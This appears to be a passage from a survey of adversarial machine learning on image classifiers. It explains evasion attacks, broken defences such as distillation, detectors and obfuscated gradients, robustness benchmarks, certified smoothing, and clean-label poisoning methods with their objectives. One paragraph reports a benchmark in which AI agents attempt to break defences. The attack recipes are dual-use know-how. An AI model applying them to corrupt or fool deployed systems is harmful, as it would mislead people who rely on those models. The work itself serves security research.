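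The constant c sets the balance between reaching the target label and keeping the change small. If c is too small, the image never reaches the target label, and if it is too large, the optimiser moves straight towards the target and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran a binary search over 20 values of c for each image. They also replaced the pixel values with a smooth function that cannot leave the legal range, so the optimiser did not get stuck at the edges.

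They chose f after testing seven candidates. The cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used was the worst, producing changes about three times as large as the best candidate did. Logits change more evenly than losses based on probabilities. Those losses barely change near the original image and then change very fast near the wrong label, so no single c suits the whole path.

The table gives their results for attacks on Inception-v3. The size of each change is its ℓ∞ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1 where one brightness level is about 0.004.

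| Attack | Success, random target | Average change | Success, least likely target | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 2% | 0.064 | 0% | none succeeded |
| Iterated gradient sign | 99% | 0.01 | 98% | 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.01 |

Repeated steps account for nearly all the gain in success, and the better objective mainly made the changes smaller. DeepFool, a 2015 attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary as if the network were linear, made changes that averaged 0.91 in ℓ2 when any wrong label was allowed. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced that average to 0.32. In one extreme case they changed an ImageNet label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, though the averages in the table are one and a half levels or more. All these attacks were tested on the same network, so the changes became smaller through better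 search alone.

### Training on the attack

An obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on digits, but generating the examples with L-BFGS was too slow for regular use. The fast gradient sign method made the defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in training to clean digits and half to adversarial ones, which they kept regenerating as the network changed. The error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on fast-gradient digits, and fell slightly on clean digits too.

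Adversarial digits built on an undefended network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than digits built on the adversarially trained network itself. This suggested a problem, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it.

Kurakin and colleagues applied the defence to ImageNet. At ε = 16, the defended network labelled 73.9% of one-step adversarial images correctly, against 29.5% for an ordinary network, and lost only 0.8 percentage points of clean accuracy. Against the iterated attack at the same ε, it labelled 1.5% correctly and the ordinary network 0.7%. The defence relied on a single step finding something close to the worst change within the budget, which it did not do.

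When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network on adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, it did better on those images than on clean ones. The method uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable change, so the network could learn to infer the label from the change. They called this label leaking.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gave a more general explanation. A network can lower its loss on one-step examples by curving its loss surface so sharply near each image that a linear approximation fails. The one-step attack relies on that approximation, so it then changes the image in the wrong direction, but adversarial examples still exist nearby. Training on iterated examples should prevent this, but Kurakin and colleagues had tried it on ImageNet without benefit. From 2017, min-max training made it work on smaller images.

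### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make networks less sensitive by shrinking the gradients that attackers follow. A network turns its logits z into probabilities with a function called the softmax, to which they added a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

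A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the correct labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

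Papernot and colleagues tested the defence against their own saliency-map attack, which uses gradients to pick a few influential pixels and changes them greatly. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for an ordinary network. They concluded that distillation had smoothed the network.

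The gradients had vanished for a numerical reason. During training the softmax divides the logits by a temperature, T, of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured a rise in their average total size from 5.8 to 482. Suppose two labels have logits of 500 and 0. At T = 100 the softmax works with 5 and 0, and the second label gets a probability of 0.7%. At T = 1 it gets e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. But the boundary between the labels is the same at either temperature, because dividing every logit by 100 does not change which is largest.

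Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put the division by T back into the saliency-map attack and made two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against a distilled network, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security.

Carlini and Wagner's new attack, published a month later, works on logits directly and succeeded against distilled networks every time. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But the temperature, which was supposed to provide the protection, had almost no correlation with the size of the change on MNIST. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and Carlini and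 Wagner could not explain why.

Papernot and colleagues assumed that a network with tiny gradients must be insensitive to small changes in its input. They could not discover the mistake through their tests, because the attack they used relied on those gradients.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial images rather than label them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their ℓ2 attack without accounting for the detectors, then tailored it to each detector that still seemed to work. In the table, "simple attacks" are the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack, which several detector designers had relied on.

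| Detector | Assumption that failed | Result without tailoring | Result with tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | An attacker will not aim at the detector too | Caught nearly all simple attacks and 98.5% of stronger ones on MNIST | Attack always succeeded with a 10% larger change |
| Separate network that inspects the image | The same | Caught 98% of stronger attacks on MNIST | Attack always succeeded with a change about 10% larger |
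| Network that inspects inner layers | Strong attacks leave the same traces as simple ones | Caught 99% of simple attacks; 81% of stronger ones, with 28% false alarms | Change 34% larger, still invisible |
| Statistics of minor image patterns | Adversarial images always disturb these patterns | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Attack left the patterns alone |
| Classifier that sees only the main image patterns | Attacks depend on minor patterns | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
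| Statistics of inner layers | L-BFGS examples are typical | Caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false alarms; 62% of stronger ones on MNIST, with 37% | Unnecessary |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | The two sets differ measurably | Missed a set of 100 adversarial images | Unnecessary |
| Distance from training images in the last hidden layer | Adversarial images lie far from real ones | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST change rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
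| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | Adversarial labels are unstable | Caught 75% of stronger attacks on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; CIFAR-10 change five times larger |
| Blurring before classification | Blur removes the attack | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No larger change needed |

To beat a detector that was itself a network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one function that had an extra label, "adversarial". An image that this function gave the target label could not also be labelled "adversarial", so the ordinary attack, run on the combined function, could fool both the classifier and the detector.

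The detector based on minor image patterns relied on a quirk of MNIST, whose images have blank borders where typical attacks leave faint marks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such borders, and the detector detected no attacks on them. A detector that measured distance from the training images did equally poorly on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

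The detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was the hardest to fool. The first attack tailored to it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then took many fixed random versions of the network and optimised the image to fool all of them at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this attack required an ℓ2 change of 1.1, five times the usual size but still invisible.

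### Unknown models and printed pictures

The smallest changes work best when the attacker has full access to the network. To simulate an attacker without it, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained a network on each half and used one network to build the attack. The altered digits fooled the other network 98% of the time, but the average ℓ2 change was 5.1, compared with about 2 for an attack with full access.

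The larger changes made networks more confident in the wrong label. When Carlini and Wagner raised κ to about 20, nearly all the adversarial digits transferred between ordinary networks. At κ = 40 they also transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one, which gave attackers a second way to break distillation, without using the distilled network's gradients. Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step examples transfer better than iterated ones. Iteration fits the change more closely to one network, which makes it less effective against another.

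Physical attacks had the same problem. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and gave the cropped photos to Inception-v3. Each row of the table covers about 100 randomly chosen images.

| Attack | ε (levels) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints |
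|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Iterated, least likely label | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Iterated, least likely label | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The iterated attack was far stronger on the image files, but printing and photographing the images usually destroyed its fine adjustments. The crude one-step attack with the largest allowed change lost almost none of its effect. Fooling the network with a printed picture therefore required a larger and coarser change. The same year, Sharif and colleagues made a different compromise in their printed attacks on face recognition, altering only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames, but by a large amount.

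Kurakin and colleagues also tested their prints on a phone app that ran a different model, and the app misclassified them. The attack thus worked through a camera and without access to the target model, but they demonstrated it with only a few images and did not measure a success rate.

The 2016 attacks did not account for the effects of the printer or camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later reported a small experiment that did. Ordinary attacks with budgets of 2 to 16 levels again failed after printing. But when the researchers computed the loss from the network's answers to real photographs of the prints, attacks with the same budgets often reduced accuracy to zero. The 2016 attacks therefore needed larger changes because of their method, and smaller changes could survive printing once the attacker accounted for the printer and camera.

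## Adversarial training and the reform of testing, 2017 to 2026

Until 2017, researchers had mostly trained networks on adversarial images from one-step attacks, and multi-step attacks still fooled those networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks against a stronger, multi-step attack. Most later image defences that have survived testing are versions of their method.

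### Training on the worst change found

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and L for the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss the most, and in the outer minimum, the defender looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

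Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the iterated attack of 2016 with a random starting point. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and change every pixel value at random by up to 8 levels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
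3. Move every pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.

For example, a pixel value of 100 may start at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which step 4 cuts back to 108. The procedure starts again for the next batch because the network and its weak points have changed.

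Danskin's theorem gives some reason to expect step 6 to lower the worst-case loss, even though the worst change shifts whenever the parameters do. At an exact inner maximum, the ordinary gradient for the altered image also gives a direction that improves the worst case. Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily during training.

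The method also depends on PGD finding a change close to the worst one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, yet their losses were all almost equal. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network (ε = 8 levels) | Accuracy |
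|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

On MNIST, a network trained with adversarial training reached 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. An ordinary network's accuracy is close to 0% under such attacks.

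Robustness lowered accuracy on clean images. One CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, nearly 8 points more than with adversarial training. Robustness also required larger networks. Small networks that could classify clean digits well learned nothing useful from PGD training and gave every image the same label.

Training time rose too, because the attack runs inside every training step. With the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10, a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that the difference grows if the robust network also has to be bigger.

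Researchers have kept looking for versions of adversarial training that use fewer attack steps and less computation. These versions can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks partway through training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half its runs. With a safeguard added, the method did not collapse in any of four runs on CIFAR-10 and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% with a small network. Only a multi-step method that needed several times as much computation did better in the comparison.

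### Defences that hid the gradient

In 2018, the machine learning conference ICLR accepted nine papers in which researchers claimed, without proof, that their defences could withstand white-box attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested all nine defences and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence deprived the attacker of a useful gradient. Defensive distillation had done much the same by accident.

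Obfuscated gradients take three forms, and Athalye and colleagues found a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** occur when a defence contains an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the image through the real defence but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of the rounding. Athalye and colleagues called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defences clean an image and return nearly the same image, so the attacker can simply leave the cleaning step out of the gradient.
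- **Stochastic gradients** occur when a defence alters the image or the network at random each time it runs. A gradient from one run then reflects the accidents of that run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence processes an image through a long loop before classifying it. If each pass halves the gradient, less than 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains after 50 passes. The attacker can restate the problem in variables that avoid the loop, or apply BPDA to the whole loop.

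The table compares the accuracy claimed for four of these defences, used without adversarial training, with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured under their attacks.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds it, for instance from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
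| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves it towards a more probable image | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, and they could not push either below its claimed accuracy.

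They also listed five warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no size limit sometimes fails.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

None of these signs should appear if the attack works properly. An attacker with no limit on the size of the changes, for example, could turn every picture plain grey. Many researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list misses some cases, especially among defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

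### How thermometer encoding failed

The designers of thermometer encoding accepted the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, so they tried to break that linearity. With ten levels, the encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the brightness to 0.69 doesn't change the code, but raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit from 0 to 1. Because the code is constant except for jumps at the thresholds, it has no useful derivative.

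The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work on thermometer encoding, so they built their own attack. Under that attack, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or 8 pixel levels. When they also used the attack for adversarial training, accuracy rose to 80%, far above anything Mądry and colleagues had achieved.

In the designers' own tests, adversarial images built on a different network, with no access to the defended one, lowered its accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign because the black-box attack had lowered accuracy more than their white-box attack.

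Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, sending each image through the real encoding but computing the gradient as if each jump were a ramp that rises steadily from the threshold. The ramp only roughly approximates how a pixel affects the answer, but errors in individual steps matter less over many steps. Without adversarial training, the network's accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget, no better than an undefended network.

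The version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. This was well below the result for adversarial training without the encoding, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The network had trained only on examples from the designers' weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

### Thirteen more defences

The 2018 results changed how researchers tested defences. Almost none of the defences examined in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the tests had become good enough by attacking thirteen defences from leading conferences, and they broke all of them.

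One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to deprive attackers of a useful gradient. In each layer, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained.

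Another defence, The Odds Are Odd, tried to detect adversarial images by adding random noise to them and checking whether the winning label's lead over the others changed. Attacks that look for the smallest change leave an image close to the boundary between labels, where noise easily changes the label. PGD instead makes the network so confident in the wrong label that noise visibly reduces that label's lead. The detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images in the designers' own tests.

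Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the network gave it the same logits as an ordinary image from another class. An altered cat image then had the logits of a typical dog image, with the dog logit ahead of the others by a normal margin. The detector caught at most 17% of these images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still raised false alarms on clean images.

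A third defence used several networks and a lot of random sampling to choose labels. Its designers had not noticed that it misclassified the same unaltered digit 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit an image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and they used only techniques already in the literature. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues mostly changed the loss that the attack optimises, looking for one that was easy to optimise and that rose as the attack got closer to success. Where a defence had many parts, they aimed at the one or two that mattered, and they ran each attack until it stopped improving. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks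 "cannot be automated".

### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

Others wanted at least a minimum test that required no skill to run. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to get wrong:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and then restarts from the best image so far.
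- The same attack with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients.

The second attack's loss avoids the numerical problem that had protected distilled networks. Suppose the three highest logits are 9 for the correct label "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". The loss divides the lead of "cat" over "dog" by its lead over "truck" and reverses the sign, which gives −(9 − 6)/(9 − 1) = −0.375. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the network's answers do not change, and the loss is −300/800, which is still −0.375. The usual cross-entropy loss would give a gradient of zero at that scale.

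AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for every model except one, where the figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models, and one model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Using different attacks mattered because another model scored 89% under the first attack and 0% under the second. The published CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

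The leaderboard RobustBench has ranked models by their AutoAttack results since 2020. It restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, because some designs make a standard attack unreliable. It is also open to adaptive attacks from outsiders and is meant to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still said that AutoAttack was widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

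A standard attack can still fail without anyone noticing. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, wrote software that watches an attack as it runs and looks for six faults:

1. The gradient is zero or missing.
2. The loss changes erratically between neighbouring points.
3. The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image.
4. The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
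5. The attack fooled a stand-in model but not the real one.
6. The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

One defence that Pintor and colleagues examined trains a group of networks to differ from one another. Its designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD and reported high robustness. When Pintor's group repeated that test on 100 images, accuracy was 48%, but the fourth indicator showed that the attack had stopped too early on every image. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%.

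The third fault was widespread. The four most popular Python libraries for such attacks returned the last image they tried, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues also ran the PGD part of AutoAttack on six respected models, most of them from RobustBench. All six showed the sixth fault on some images, so their published robust accuracy may be too high.

### The gap that remains

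Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. These were the best results in July 2026:

| Test | Budget | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 44.0% for the 2017 network to 66.56% for the 2021 leader, as listed in *RobustBench* (2020), and then to 75.28% for a 2024 model. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 92.2% and then 93.6%. The leaderboard had no newer entries than the 2024 model.

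The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the models differ in design. Bunzel also paired each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. In these pairs, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two robust models beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Roughly half the pairs matched only approximately in design, though all the ImageNet pairs matched exactly.

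Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

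Guided by this formula, they trained a network on 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. More efficient training or better network designs would change this estimate.

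People may not score above 90% on the same test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the adversarial images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produces no longer fit their original labels. A change of 8 levels can be enough to make a blurry 32-by-32-pixel horse look like something else. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the test, because some reasonable answers count as wrong.

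### Guarantees from random noise

The main certified defence for large networks is randomised smoothing, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the version now in general use. The method turns any classifier into a new one, which adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

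Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the result of the vote, where:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the centre of the bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

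The proof works because the attacker can move only the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. After a small move, the old and new clouds still mostly overlap, so the vote cannot shift far. In the worst case, the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. A change of size 0.3 then lowers the share of "cat" votes from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The proof does not depend on the network's internals, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

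The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can compute p_A exactly and the defender must estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 99.3%. With σ = 0.5, this caps the radius at about 1.23. A larger radius requires either many more samples, which makes each classification slower, or more noise, which hides detail and lowers accuracy.

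The certified changes are also small. The 2019 paper certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified under any change with an ℓ2 size below 0.5. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values in an ImageNet picture of the usual size, shifts each value by a third of a brightness level. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training against larger changes on data such as CIFAR-10.

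Finally, a certificate covers only changes within its radius. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes to colour and shading that are large in norm but hard to notice. The classifier can then give the altered image a wrong label and certify it. The proof remains correct because the altered image lies outside the radius certified for the original, but a user who sees the certificate may wrongly trust the label.

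### Robustness to one kind of change

The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every one by 8 levels stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by 127 levels, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Training a network against one budget therefore leaves out the most extreme changes that the other allows.

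Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited protection against attacks that use other distance measures. Mądry and colleagues had been more hopeful because their MNIST network stayed accurate when they used PGD to make large ℓ2 changes. But Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tried a wider range of attacks and found the same defence highly vulnerable to ℓ2 changes and to changes in a few pixels.

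One remedy is to train against several kinds of image changes at once. For each training image, the defender runs one attack per norm and trains on the most damaging result, or on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried both methods in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network trained against several attacks was as robust to each as a network trained against that attack alone. They also proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model, which suggests that better training cannot always remove it. Joint training also takes more computation, because each added norm requires another attack at each training step.

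The choice of network may slightly improve robustness to kinds of changes not used in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained several designs against ℓ∞ changes and also tested them on changes measured in other norms. A convolutional network was the most robust to ℓ∞ changes, but a transformer held up best against the others.

### Automating the attacker

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, but adaptive attacks still depended on experts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the experts' work. Their co-author Tramèr had said in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In the benchmark, an AI agent has to break defences against adversarial images without human help. Some of the defences are written like homework exercises, with clean, simple code, while others use the original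 code from published research.

The team's agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on real defences. Even so, the agent was already doing part of what Tramèr and colleagues had thought impossible to automate. These results date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming and security research, so current systems can probably break a larger share.

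## Poisoned training data, 2017 to 2026

The crudest way to make a network misclassify one chosen picture is to add that picture to the training data with the wrong label. Anyone who checks the labels can spot the error, and the attacker needs control over the labels, as in the 2012 attack on support vector machines. From 2018, researchers designed poisoned pictures that a human checker would label correctly. Most of these attacks change the model's answer on a single target picture and leave its accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. The attacker never alters the target picture.

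### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start with a target image t, such as an aeroplane that the attacker wants the network to call a frog, and a base image b, an ordinary picture of a frog. The poisoned image p is the solution of:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

Here f(x) is the image's features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label. Minimising the distance between f(x) and f(t) gives the poison almost the same features as the aeroplane. The term weighted by β keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the frog. Both distances can be small at once because a tiny, well-chosen change to the pixels can move the features a long way, which is also why adversarial examples exist. A person therefore sees a frog and labels the image "frog".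 When the victim trains on this image, the boundary between the classes shifts to put the image's features on the frog side, and the aeroplane ends up on that side too.

The attack works best when the victim takes a ready-made network and retrains only its last layer, a common way to adapt a network to a new task. Shafahi and colleagues did this with Inception-v3, using 1,800 clean pictures of dogs and fish and one poisoned picture. They repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets and succeeded every time, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The success rate was still 100% when no pixel value in the poison differed from the base image by more than 2 levels. This was partly because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

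When all the layers were retrained, a single poisoned image failed. The attack relies on flaws in the earlier layers, which give a picture of a frog the features of an aeroplane. Training on that picture with the label "frog" corrects those flaws, so the picture's features move back towards those of other frogs, while the target aeroplane's features stay where they were. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from 50 different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. With these poisons, a small CIFAR-10 network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The poisons were 0.1% of the training images, but the overlay changed them by much more than 2 levels per pixel and was easier to see for some pairs of classes than for others.

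Even this network started from pretrained weights. A network trained from scratch starts with random features, which change throughout training, so the attacker can't know where in feature space to put the poison. The attacker has a similar problem if the victim uses a different pretrained network from the one the poison was built against. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's network, and builds poisons against several networks at once to make them more likely to work on a network the attacker doesn't have.

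### Matching the gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, aimed at the training steps instead of the features. If the target were in the training data with the attacker's label, it would contribute a gradient, which we can call g_t, that pushes the network's parameters towards the desired mistake. The attacker cannot insert the mislabelled target, but can slightly alter some correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, g_p, points in nearly the same direction:

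minimise 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Suppose a network has only two parameters and g_t is (3, 4). If the unaltered images have a combined gradient of (4, −3), it is at right angles to g_t and the objective is 1, so training on these images does not help the attacker. If the altered images have a combined gradient of (4, 3), the objective falls to 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A small training step that fits the altered images then also moves the network towards mislabelling the target. The formula ignores the lengths of the gradients because they vary greatly during training.

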